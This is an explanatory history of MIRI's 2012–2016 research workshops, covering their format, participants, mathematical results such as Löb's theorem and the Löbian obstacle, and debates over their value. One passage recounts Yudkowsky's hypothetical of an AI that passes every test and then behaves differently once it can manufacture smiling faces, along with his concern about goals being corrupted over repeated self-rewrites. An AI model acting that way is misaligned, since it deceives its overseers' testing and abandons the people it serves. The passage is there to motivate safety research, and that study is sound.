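# The MIRI research workshops of 2012 to 2016: what they produced and whom they drew in

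## MIRI's research problem and the logic behind it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran its research workshops between November 2012 and December 2016. They were small meetings, mostly by invitation, on mathematical problems about agents that reason about and rewrite themselves. MIRI's staff wanted to know how to build a highly capable artificial intelligence that reliably does what is good for people. They called this study Friendly AI at the time, and its mathematical part was later called agent foundations. MIRI has credited the workshops with several results in logic and decision theory. People familiar with the work disagree about whether the workshops caused those results, whether they drew in mathematicians, and whether the results were valuable.

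### From public outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Until 2004 the institute was in effect Yudkowsky alone. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, above all an annual public conference called the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, the Sequences.

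MIRI published little research from 2000 to 2012. For those years, the research part of its *2013 in Review* lists a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. Yudkowsky had done more in private, some of it with Marcello Herreshoff, including work in the summer of 2009 on the problem at the centre of this section. MIRI rated his unpublished progress over that period far above everything that it and its workshops produced in 2013. Outsiders could not check that rating, but because of this earlier work, some of the problems taken to the workshops were already several years old.

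The institute changed direction in early 2013, when it also took its new name. By then it had sold the Summit to Singularity University and turned its rationality training into a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI (2013) explained that its staff, after consulting more than 20 outside advisers, had decided to put less effort into outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. They doubted that further outreach would add much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were also taking up the subject, and both had a university prestige that MIRI could not match.

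MIRI could instead have worked on strategy, meaning how AI might develop and which interventions would help, but few people had the knowledge to contribute, and academics seldom took up such speculative work. It could also have worked on the philosophical side of Friendly AI, such as how to extrapolate human values, but nobody yet knew how to state those problems precisely. MIRI argued that a precise mathematical problem could interest a mathematician who did not share its view of why the problem mattered. As evidence, it cited a draft result on its blog that drew comments within hours from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians. The comments showed that a well-posed problem could briefly get mathematicians' attention, but not that they would work on it.

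MIRI's two leading figures did not have quite the same reasons for doing technical research. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI should do the work itself. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, agreed that nobody else would start, but he also expected some strategic insights to come only from attempting the technical problem, and thought technical work attracted abler people. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics present, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

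At the end of 2013 MIRI had only five full-time employees. Four worked in operations, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. In April it had also counted Carl Shulman as a staff researcher, but he was expected to spend nearly all of the year on strategy, and Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on strategic questions. MIRI therefore needed people from outside to do much technical research. It estimated that a small workshop would cost about $5,000, and preferred to run several before hiring anyone. It hoped to use the workshops to find future employees, make its research problems more widely known and make progress on them.

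### Decision theory before the workshops

MIRI had held a similar meeting in March 2010, a workshop on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and Anna Salamon attended, and about a dozen others joined some of the discussions. The workshop led to a mailing list. By MIRI's account, the list produced much of the progress of the next few years in the decision theories that interested the group, mostly through people who did not work for MIRI: Dai, Armstrong, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov.

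Important work appeared before the 2010 meeting on LessWrong, a public forum on rationality that Yudkowsky had founded. Yudkowsky had developed timeless decision theory around 2005 but had not written it up in much detail, and Dai saw little hope that he would publish it soon. Dai therefore combined ideas from the forum with some of his own in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked readers to imagine themselves as a decision algorithm that has its own source code, S, and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output string Y. His answer became updateless decision theory, which *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* dates to 2009. An agent that follows this theory in effect takes the action it would have committed to before observing anything.

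MIRI classified most of this work as research it had enabled rather than produced. A group was already exchanging results by forum and email before the later workshops, so any claim that those workshops created the field has to take that group into account.

An agent that reads its own source code has to reason about its own reasoning, and mathematical logic has exact theorems about such reasoning. Patrick LaVictoire, whose expository note on the subject MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), gave this as the reason so many MIRI papers cite a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem shows, in the simplest setting, the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

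### How arithmetic can express facts about proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a simple program can check it.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, along with the usual logical vocabulary. Its axioms specify how these operations behave and include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The notation PA ⊢ S means that PA proves the sentence S.

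PA is a theory of numbers, but it can also express facts about proofs. Kurt Gödel gave each symbol a number and then combined the numbers of a whole sentence into one, for example as exponents of successive primes. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" the number 2, the sentence 0 = 0 gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it gets a code in the same way. We can then calculate whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another, and PA has a formula that expresses this relation.

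The box, □S, abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of S". It is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ S. The latter is a claim that a person makes about PA from outside, whereas □S is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove. Three facts connect them:

- **Checking.** If PA ⊢ S, then PA ⊢ □S. Given an actual proof, PA can verify it.
- **Chaining.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). PA can show that provable premises yield provable conclusions.
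- **Checking, from inside.** PA ⊢ □S → □□S. PA can prove that checking always works.

The self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma, which states that for any property of code numbers that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property.

Applying the lemma to the property of having no proof gives a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it could verify the proof, so PA ⊢ □G. But the equivalence would also give PA ⊢ ¬□G, and PA would contradict itself. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. PA cannot refute G either, provided that it proves no falsehoods. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The argument works for any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise, so adding a new axiom does not make PA complete. Gödel's second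 theorem is that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. That consistency is expressed by the sentence ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose that the language of arithmetic had a formula True(n) that held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma would supply a liar sentence L, equivalent to the claim that True does not hold of L's own code. If L is true, the formula holds of its code, so L is false. If L is false, the formula does not hold of its code, so L is true. No such formula can therefore exist. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the theorem as a formal version of the liar paradox. The parallel construction for provability gives no contradiction, because a sentence can be true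 and unprovable, as G is. Participants in the November 2012 workshop looked for a way around Tarski's theorem using probabilities.

### Löb's theorem

For any sentence S, the statement □S → S means "if PA proves S, then S is true". Anyone who trusts PA accepts every statement of this form. Löb's theorem sets a severe limit on which of them PA can prove:

If PA ⊢ □S → S, then PA ⊢ S.

To prove it, assume that PA ⊢ □S → S. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence C, in effect "if C is provable, then S", such that PA ⊢ C ↔ (□C → S). PA then proves each of these lines:

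1. □C → □(□C → S). PA proves that C implies □C → S; checking and chaining turn that into a statement about provability.
2. □C → (□□C → □S), by chaining applied to line 1.
3. □C → □□C, by checking from inside.
4. □C → □S, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □C → S, from line 4 and the assumption that □S → S.
6. C, because C is equivalent to line 5.
7. □C, by checking applied to line 6.
8. S, from lines 5 and 7.

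The proof doesn't use the assumption until line 5, and then it derives S without any evidence for S. So PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true" only when it already proves S, which makes the assurance unnecessary.

Gödel's second theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem. The LessWrong discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* illustrates this with the statement 2 + 2 = 5. PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so in PA "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved the first statement, it would also prove the second, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 2 + 2 = 5.

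### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent, A, runs a city's water supply. A can always do nothing, which we assume is safe. It takes any other action only if it has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe. A clever but not fully reliable component can suggest actions, because A checks the proof before acting. Fallenstein and Soares analyse a more general agent of this kind, which uses set theory and requires a proof that an action's expected utility is at least that of a default. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

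A's designers have a short argument for trusting it. A either does nothing, which is safe, or has a proof in PA that its action is safe, and whatever PA proves is true.

Now the suggestion is to build a successor, B, which follows the same rule on faster hardware and finds more proofs. A may build B only if it can prove that whatever B does will be safe. It cannot go through B's future actions one at a time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that a parent able to work out in advance what its successor would do in every scenario would already have the successor's abilities, and the successor would be no smarter. A has to argue from B's design, as its own designers did:

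- **The code.** If B takes an action x other than doing nothing, then □Safe(x). A can prove this by inspecting B's program.
- **The default.** Doing nothing is safe. A can prove this too.
- **The trust step.** For every action x, □Safe(x) → Safe(x).
- **The conclusion.** Whatever B does is safe.

Löb's theorem blocks the approval at the trust step. For the action of poisoning the reservoir, this step includes the statement "if PA proves that poisoning the reservoir is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that statement only if it also proves that poisoning the reservoir is safe. The same holds for every other action, so A could complete the argument only in a theory that proves every action safe. PA does not prove this, so A finds no proof and does not build B.

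A cannot prove even a much weaker assurance. Suppose A can prove that poisoning the reservoir is *not* safe, and wants to prove that B will never find a proof that it is, written ¬□Safe(x). PA proves that an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof of ¬□Safe(x) would yield a proof of ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

B is as trustworthy as A, and none of this points to a defect in it. The designers' argument assumed that whatever PA proves is true. People can accept that assumption from outside PA, but A cannot derive it because A is confined to PA.

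The obvious fix is to give A the trust step as an extra axiom. If A reasons in this stronger theory while B stays with PA, the proof works, but the successor then reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, which later work tried to avoid. If B is to use the stronger theory too, the axiom has to cover proofs in that same theory, including proofs of ⊥. The theory then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and an agent using it could prove any action safe.

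It is less clear how much this matters for real systems. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend the model on the grounds that source code is a natural subject for proof and that a self-improving system would probably seek proof-like confidence before changing its own code. Soares and Fallenstein add that engineers already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust*, however, Demski (2025) recalls Armstrong's 2013 observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. More than eleven years after MIRI made the problem a priority, Demski's paper sketches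 some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

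## How the workshops were run, 2012 to 2016

MIRI's three aims for the workshops were recruitment, wider exposure for its agenda and progress on open problems. It had the same aims for the problem descriptions it was publishing at the time. These aims do not all suit the same kind of meeting, because newcomers need a day or more of teaching before they can work on the problems, while people who already know them can start on the first morning. The format changed several times between 2012 and 2016, partly because MIRI's priorities among these aims changed.

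Some of the topics have technical names. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical statements that the axioms settle but nobody has yet worked out. Tiling agents are agents that can approve successors built on their own pattern. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor more intelligent than the reasoner. The table follows MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of the meetings and their participants. Workshop lengths include the first and last days.

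| Date | Place | Length | Present | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 8 days | 4 | Löbian obstacle |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 22 days | 12 (5 throughout) | Several open problems |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 7 days | 11 | Reflective agents, logical uncertainty |
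| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 13 | Löbian obstacle, logic and probability |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 days | 9 | Decision theory, tiling agents |
| 4–6 May 2015 | Berkeley | 3 days | 9 | Decision theory (introductory) |
| 29–31 May 2015 | Berkeley | 3 days | 11 | Logical uncertainty (introductory) |
| 12–14 June 2015 | Berkeley | 3 days | 11 | Decision theory (introductory) |
| 26–28 June 2015 | Berkeley | 3 days | 11 | Vingean reflection (introductory) |
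| 7–9 August 2015 | Berkeley | 3 days | 11 | Logical uncertainty (introductory) |
| 28–30 August 2015 | Berkeley | 3 days | 11 | Decision theory (introductory) |
| 1–3 April 2016 | Berkeley | 3 days | 8 | Self-reference, type theory, formal verification |
| 28–29 May 2016 | Berkeley | 2 days | 20 | Transparency (colloquium) |
| 4–5 June 2016 | Berkeley | 2 days | 14 | Robustness and error tolerance (colloquium) |
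| 11–12 June 2016 | Berkeley | 2 days | 20 | Preference specification (colloquium) |
| 17 June 2016 | Berkeley | 1 day | 20 | Agent models, multi-agent dilemmas (colloquium) |
| 12–14 August 2016 | Berkeley | 3 days | 9 | Decision theory |
| 26–28 August 2016 | Berkeley | 3 days | 11 | Machine learning and safety |
| 21–23 October 2016 | Berkeley | 3 days | 8 | Machine learning and safety |
| 11–13 November 2016 | Berkeley | 3 days | 13 | Agent foundations, various |
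| 1–3 December 2016 | Berkeley | 3 days | 10 | Machine learning and safety |

### From one experiment to a series

The November 2012 workshop was an experiment. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Mihály Bárász of Google spent a week on one approach to the Löbian obstacle and produced the core of a paper on truth and probability. MIRI took that success as a reason to hold more workshops. It was weak evidence for the format in general, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already worked on the obstacle together in 2009.

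MIRI chose almost the opposite design for April 2013. It gathered as many people as it could to work on as many open problems as possible, hoping to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. MIRI announced in March that the four participants from November and eight new people would meet from 3 to 11 April, and that the original four would then continue alone until 24 April. In the end, five people stayed for all three weeks, and MIRI attributed the others' shorter stays to scheduling constraints. The original plan also had eight of the twelve leaving after nine days, so "twelve people for three weeks" overstates the size of the meeting.

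MIRI saw the most progress that April on three problems for which a participant already had a framework. Christiano had one for truth, Patrick LaVictoire for cooperation between programs, and Benya Fallenstein for the Löbian obstacle. Encouraged, MIRI decided to hold further workshops that would be smaller and more focused.

The July workshop was smaller than April's. Eight people met for a week, and by MIRI's estimate they made less progress per day than the April group. MIRI did not explain the difference or say how it had measured progress. In September it turned to decision theory. The eleven participants included Dai, Drescher and Slepnev, who had all been exchanging ideas on the subject before the workshops began.

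The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop at Oxford, the first that MIRI held outside Berkeley. Eleven people worked again on the July topics there, as did thirteen at the December workshop in Berkeley about two weeks later. MIRI said the progress from November carried over into December, but only three people attended both workshops: Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Gregory Wheeler of LMU Munich.

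Across the five workshops of 2013, 35 people filled 55 places. Yudkowsky came to all five, Fallenstein to four and Christiano to three. Another eleven came twice. The remaining 21, a majority, came once, for a week or less.

MIRI published the names of confirmed participants in advance and asked others to apply. Its announcements for the July and September workshops invited people with a strong mathematics background. MIRI (2013) promised to tell applicants about later workshops long before it announced them publicly.

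### Tutorials and the choice of problems

Every workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems for that meeting. Seven visitors came for the first day only, including the logician Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver. MIRI estimated that the tutorials introduced about 35 people, visitors included, to problems they had not known well. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein already knew the problems. In a one-week workshop, the teaching could take two of the seven days, a large share if the aim was to prove new theorems.

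First-time participants seem to have enjoyed themselves. They rated from 0 to 10 how happy they were that they had come, and the median answer was 8.5. However, they had chosen to spend a week on the subject, and the question did not cover what they had learned or whether they would continue with it.

MIRI chose the general subject of a workshop beforehand, but the participants still had to find questions precise enough to work on. In September 2013 they brainstormed "well-posed problems" in decision theory and invented toy problems, such as one they called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. They also tried to extend LaVictoire's work and formalise updateless decision theory.

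At other times they started from a draft or an existing proposal. Yudkowsky brought a draft on tiling agents to the April workshop, revised it heavily in response to the workshop, and published it in June. In December the participants started from Abram Demski's proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They looked for a case where it seemed to give the wrong answer, found one, and then tried other proposals but finished none of them.

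Participants could work on different problems. According to MIRI, the April participants pursued several problems at once, and the December workshop had two main themes, the Löbian obstacle and probability in mathematics.

The MIRI Summer Fellows program, which trained 14 people in June 2016, followed much the same sequence of teaching and joint work. After a four-day retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, the fellows took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and then spent three days working together on research topics. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* compares those three days to a MIRI research workshop.

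### Writing up results on the spot

The early workshops produced results faster than the participants wrote them up. MIRI expected the paper from the November 2012 workshop to take months. Its list of workshops, which has entries up to July 2018, still describes some results from April, July and September 2013 as unfinished write-ups. Outside readers and newcomers could not check or build on results that had not been fully written up.

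Few people could do the writing, which was part of the difficulty. The tiling agents paper alone took about two months of researchers' time. MIRI tried to spare researchers some of the work of describing open problems. Yudkowsky posted rough accounts of problems to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several others turned them into clearer posts for LessWrong. They published the first post in December 2013.

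At the December workshop, the participants instead set aside time during the week and in the days immediately after it to write short, admittedly rough reports while the results were fresh. Fallenstein wrote three of the seven reports, and Jeremy Hahn, Nate Soares, Nisan Stiennon and Yudkowsky wrote one each.

People sometimes wrote up ideas that were not their own. Soares wrote up a construction named after Fallenstein, and Stiennon wrote up an answer that Will Sawin had guessed correctly and Fallenstein had not. One report recorded a conjecture that had turned out to be false. The failed conjecture would hardly have justified a paper, but a short note could save others from trying the same idea.

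Hahn argued in one report that Demski's proposal gave a probability of about one half where the evidence called for 90 per cent. Readers online objected that the report's central example handled the evidence incorrectly, and Demski was not convinced that his proposal had the problem. Hahn conceded that the rushed report might contain a mistake. Publishing quick reports let outsiders criticise specific claims much sooner than a paper would have, but the reports were working notes, and the seven of them should not be counted as seven finished results.

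### Veterans in 2014, newcomers in 2015

MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, over nine days in May. MIRI (2014) announced decision theory and tiling agents as the subjects. All nine participants had attended before, so they could work with little introductory teaching, but the workshop brought in no new people. MIRI again invited mathematicians to apply for future workshops, though the next one was a year away.

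MIRI seems to have spent much of 2014 on writing and recruiting rather than on meetings. Its *2014 review* (2015) counted two new research fellows and 14 technical papers and reports, including an overview of a new technical agenda.

MIRI also began to support local workshops elsewhere under the name MIRIx. Volunteers organised them, and MIRI offered to reimburse their expenses. A MIRIx workshop could be an evening with friends, some MIRI papers and a whiteboard, or last several days. One of MIRI's aims was to find people to invite to its main workshops. MIRI reported in its 2014 review that around 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop by then. That was more than twice as many as had attended the main workshops in 2013.

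By early 2015 MIRI had a published agenda to teach and people who wanted to learn it. Before MIRI had sent out all its invitations, about 25 researchers had confirmed that they were interested in a summer workshop and free to attend. Most had not been to one before.

MIRI responded by holding six introductory workshops between May and August. Each lasted three days and covered one topic from the agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Four staff members, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky, attended all six. Five guests joined them at the first workshop and seven at each of the others.

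The six workshops that summer drew 40 people from outside the staff, none of whom came twice. Going by the names in MIRI's list, 35 of them had not attended any earlier workshop. The series took 18 days, whereas the 2013 workshops had taken 50 days and involved 35 people, including Yudkowsky. The shorter format introduced researchers to the agenda much faster.

A three-day workshop left much less time to solve problems. MIRI said the workshops were for discussing open problems and starting projects and collaborations, and for each of the six it listed one or more online posts about projects begun there. In work from the first workshop, for example, Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, proposed an informal conjecture about the lengths of proofs. Malo Bourgon (2016) recounted in *2015 in review* that the conjecture was later revised and that Sam Eisenstat, another guest at that workshop, showed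 both versions to be false. Much of the mathematics came after the workshop, which had produced the question and introduced people who could answer it.

By then MIRI had other formats for longer or more advanced work. In 2015 it also sponsored a three-week Summer Fellows program and 36 MIRIx events, ran six research retreats, and helped to organise a decision theory conference in Cambridge and a ten-week seminar series at UC Berkeley. In 2013 MIRI had relied mainly on the research workshop for all three jobs. By 2015 the workshop was one of several formats and served mostly to introduce people to the agenda.

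### The colloquium and the small meetings of 2016

At the first workshop of 2016, in April, eight people spent three days on automated theorem provers and type theory, a family of formal languages suited to both programs and proofs. They wanted to study systems that contain models of themselves, a subject close to that of the earliest workshops, but they used tools from computer science.

A much larger event followed in the summer, when MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI from 27 May to 17 June. The stated goal, in MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), was to start conversations and collaborations between AI scientists with varied backgrounds and interests. The questions came from research priorities published by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and included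 how to make systems transparent, tolerant of errors and responsive to what people want. Most were not closely related to MIRI's mathematical agenda.

The colloquium was also much more open than the workshops. Anyone could apply to attend any part of it, and applicants could propose a talk or a topic for discussion. Talks ran from Wednesday to Friday, hands-on workshops ran at weekends, and the days in between were for open discussion. Attendance, lunches and dinners were free, and MIRI helped some people with travel and accommodation.

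More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended over the 22 days, which included 17 talks. An average of 15 people attended each talk or workshop day, not many more than attended the December 2013 workshop. Each of the four associated workshops had its own subject. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, 20 people took part in each of them except the one on robustness, which had 14. The workshop on preference specification, the problem of stating what a system should aim for, attracted the most activity.

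Attendees gave positive feedback but thought the colloquium would have been better with more structure. MIRI concluded that it should compress the schedule of any similar event and make it more focused, like its earlier workshops. It held five smaller three-day meetings between August and December of that year, each with 8 to 13 participants.

Two of the five workshops resumed the series on logic and probability, which had stopped in May 2014. The August meeting was again only for veterans of earlier workshops. In 2014, Yudkowsky had been the only one of the nine participants whom MIRI listed as its own. In August 2016, seven of the nine were MIRI researchers, as were six of the thirteen in November. MIRI had hired several people from its earlier workshops, so many of the experienced participants were now on its staff.

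The other three were for people with a background in machine learning. Participants worked on long-term safety problems that they could already model in existing systems. These workshops followed a change in MIRI's research plans. Malo Bourgon reported limited progress during 2015 on making systems tolerant of errors and on specifying values, and said that both would receive more attention under a new research programme on machine learning. Only three of the eleven participants at the late August workshop were MIRI researchers, compared with five of the eight in October and five of the ten in December.

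MIRI held four more weekend workshops in 2017 and 2018. The last, in July 2018, was mainly for research interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley.

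## The main views of what the workshops achieved

People could hold at least four views about which part of the workshops mattered. MIRI's staff held one, and critics who met them in 2013 held another. The other two are possible readings of the record but have no obvious named advocate.

### Research aimed at a safety problem

The organisers believed that people find different mathematics when they are trying to solve a safety problem. In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that someone who treats these questions as material for a mathematics journal can work on topics very close to MIRI's interests and still produce nothing of value to it. In his judgement, the people who thought explicitly about Friendly AI had contributed most.

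The November 2012 workshop seemed to support him. The four participants wanted a basis for agents that reason about themselves, and MIRI (2013) announced that they had found what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough to provide one. They had also applied the method to set theory, where it allowed unrestricted comprehension, the principle that every property defines a set. In ordinary logic, this principle leads to contradictions.

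According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the October 2013 strategy conversation, Yudkowsky said that MIRI needed to make a problem precise, to the point where it was 50 or 80 per cent solved, before it could pass the problem to anyone else. Two of the critics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to formalise problems once they understand them. If they were right, sending a clear description to the right people might have achieved much of what the workshops did.

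Muehlhauser also felt that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all the years from 2000 to 2012, and possibly more. He called this impression subjective and unsurprising, since 2013 was the first year in which MIRI had tried to produce such research. He counted five papers and the seven December reports, but he did not credit two of the papers to a workshop: Alex Altair's comparison of decision algorithms and a philosophical paper that Muehlhauser co-wrote. His comparison is therefore better evidence that MIRI's output rose because its priorities changed than because it held workshops.

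Nothing in the review goes as far as the stronger claim that nobody would otherwise have found this mathematics. Muehlhauser reported that he had found earlier related work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. For example, several economists and computer scientists had studied cooperation between similar agents, and Schmidhuber had studied stable self-improvement. Muehlhauser thought none of them had solved the problems in the form MIRI needed. Still, other researchers had come close to these questions without MIRI's help, and it is hard to say how much further they would have gone.

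The July 2013 workshop supports the organisers' view more clearly. According to MIRI, the workshop's main result was a proof about systems that learn mathematical laws from examples. If such a system becomes certain of every true law of the form "all numbers have this checkable property", it can give probability zero to some more complex truths. Demski's earlier work had raised the subject, but the proof came from the workshop.

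### Ideas that predate the meetings

Another view is that a few people developed the main ideas over several years, and the workshops only helped them finish sooner. Most of the evidence for this comes from MIRI's own accounts. According to Muehlhauser, early versions of many of the problems MIRI described in 2013 came from Yudkowsky's earlier private work, as did one of the methods in that year's paper on tiling agents.

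MIRI credited Christiano with the idea behind the result on truth and said that it was developed further at a series of workshops. The credit doesn't establish when he had the idea, which may have been at the first workshop.

Much of the earlier work on decision theory took place online. In *Intellectual progress inside and outside academia*, a discussion later copied to LessWrong, Dai asked Yudkowsky what kept academics from inventing anything like Bitcoin or the timeless and updateless decision theories. Dai was assuming that informal groups had made advances that universities had not. Someone who accepts this could give the forum and the mailing list more credit than the workshops.

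The best-documented example is the work on cooperation between programs. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation*, a case study based on conversations with many of the contributors, traces that work to a December 2011 post by Slepnev. LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, had begun drafting the paper by September 2012, two months before the first workshop.

His online posts drew little reaction, however, so during a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2012 he sought out Yudkowsky, Christiano and Nisan Stiennon, a graduate student at Stanford. They encouraged him to continue. In August Slepnev, who was also visiting, pointed out a fatal flaw in his proposal, which he then repaired. Meeting in person clearly helped, though none of these meetings was a MIRI research workshop.

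The case study also contains evidence against this reading, because participants at the April 2013 workshop did a good deal more than finish a draft. LaVictoire had noticed in October 2012 that his program failed his own test of optimality, and the work had advanced little since then. At the workshop, the participants arrived at a broader class of programs and looked for ways to check mechanically how any two of them would play. Near the end, Christiano devised what became the paper's central program.

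### Sound mathematics with doubtful relevance

The critics at the October 2013 meeting doubted that this kind of mathematics would make AI safer, but they did not attack the theorems. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, and Holden Karnofsky co-headed GiveWell, which evaluates charities. MIRI had held four workshops by then, so they were criticising the programme's direction and could not take later results into account.

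Karnofsky asked whether the work was likely to have a direct effect on how AI turned out. Steinhardt disputed that reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, was widely acknowledged as an important problem in AI. He also thought logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI, whereas statistical ones could be very robust without strong assumptions. If he was right, a theorem about agents that act only on proofs might be correct but describe a kind of system nobody would build.

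In the transcript that MIRI published, Yudkowsky gave much the same defence that Fallenstein and Soares later gave: the proofs would be about the system's own reasoning, not the outside world. He worried that errors could accumulate as a system rewrote itself. If each rewrite had an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals survived 100 rewrites would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after 1,000 rewrites it would be close to zero. Yudkowsky hoped for a guarantee that would carry over from one rewrite to the next, so that each rewrite did not add a new risk.

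He also distrusted testing, because a system may pass every test and then behave differently when its circumstances change. He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy only because it has no other way to make them smile. Once it can manufacture smiling faces, it no longer needs the people. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. An AI able to make people smile would already need a detailed model of them, and Amodei thought it strange that its designers would give it such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference perfectly well, but its designers would have misunderstood it because they knew only how it had behaved so far.

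This gives a reason to want guarantees about self-modification, but it does not show that the workshops' theorems lead towards such guarantees for systems that learn from data, which was the critics' main doubt. Karnofsky added that many of the hardest problems might be easier to solve later, with help from more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky feared that there would not be enough time by then.

Yudkowsky also had never had much hope that the workshops' results could make an unrelated AI project's system safe decades later. He thought they would be useful to a project that had taken the danger seriously from the start. Their practical value therefore depends on whether such a project exists and whether it builds the kind of system the mathematics applies to.

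Soares later gave a more optimistic assessment in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*. He said he would have been thrilled to see serious progress within five years on any of the big open problems in MIRI's agenda. Scott Garrabrant then "promptly" developed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which Soares counted as serious progress on two or perhaps three of them. But MIRI had chosen those problems itself, so solving them would not reassure a critic who doubted they were the right ones.

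### People rather than theorems

Another view is that the workshops served mainly to find and train researchers. Karnofsky suggested in 2013 that MIRI aimed both to do useful work and to attract the right community. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but he wanted people who would do research more than people who would influence others. Muehlhauser hoped participants would think about strategy too, so he was recruiting them for a reading group on a draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the strategic problems of advanced AI.

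MIRI's participant lists show at least eight people first with another affiliation and later with MIRI: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Garrabrant, Demski, Andrew Critch, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They had a large part in what MIRI did next. Soares recalled that he, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky drafted the agent foundations agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Soares and Fallenstein had both attended workshops before joining the staff.

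Attending a workshop before being hired does not prove that the workshop was the reason for the hire. Fallenstein had taken part in the online discussions of decision theory before the workshops and brought an approach to the Löbian obstacle to the April 2013 meeting. Soares had prepared by studying textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses. Muehlhauser thought Soares could not have attended a workshop in 2013 without this preparation, so the list deserves some of the credit.

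The workshops seem to have had less effect on people whom MIRI did not hire. Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops had introduced many researchers to the subject, but that less independent work had followed than he had hoped. As for the people MIRI did hire, a reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff who might have been recruited largely for their technical knowledge could adapt to MIRI's turn towards policy and outreach that year.

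The workshops' recruiting is hard to separate from their mathematical results. Garrabrant attended his first workshop in May 2015 and had joined MIRI by August 2016. If the workshop led him to MIRI, it deserves some credit for logical induction, even if he did none of the decisive work at the workshop.

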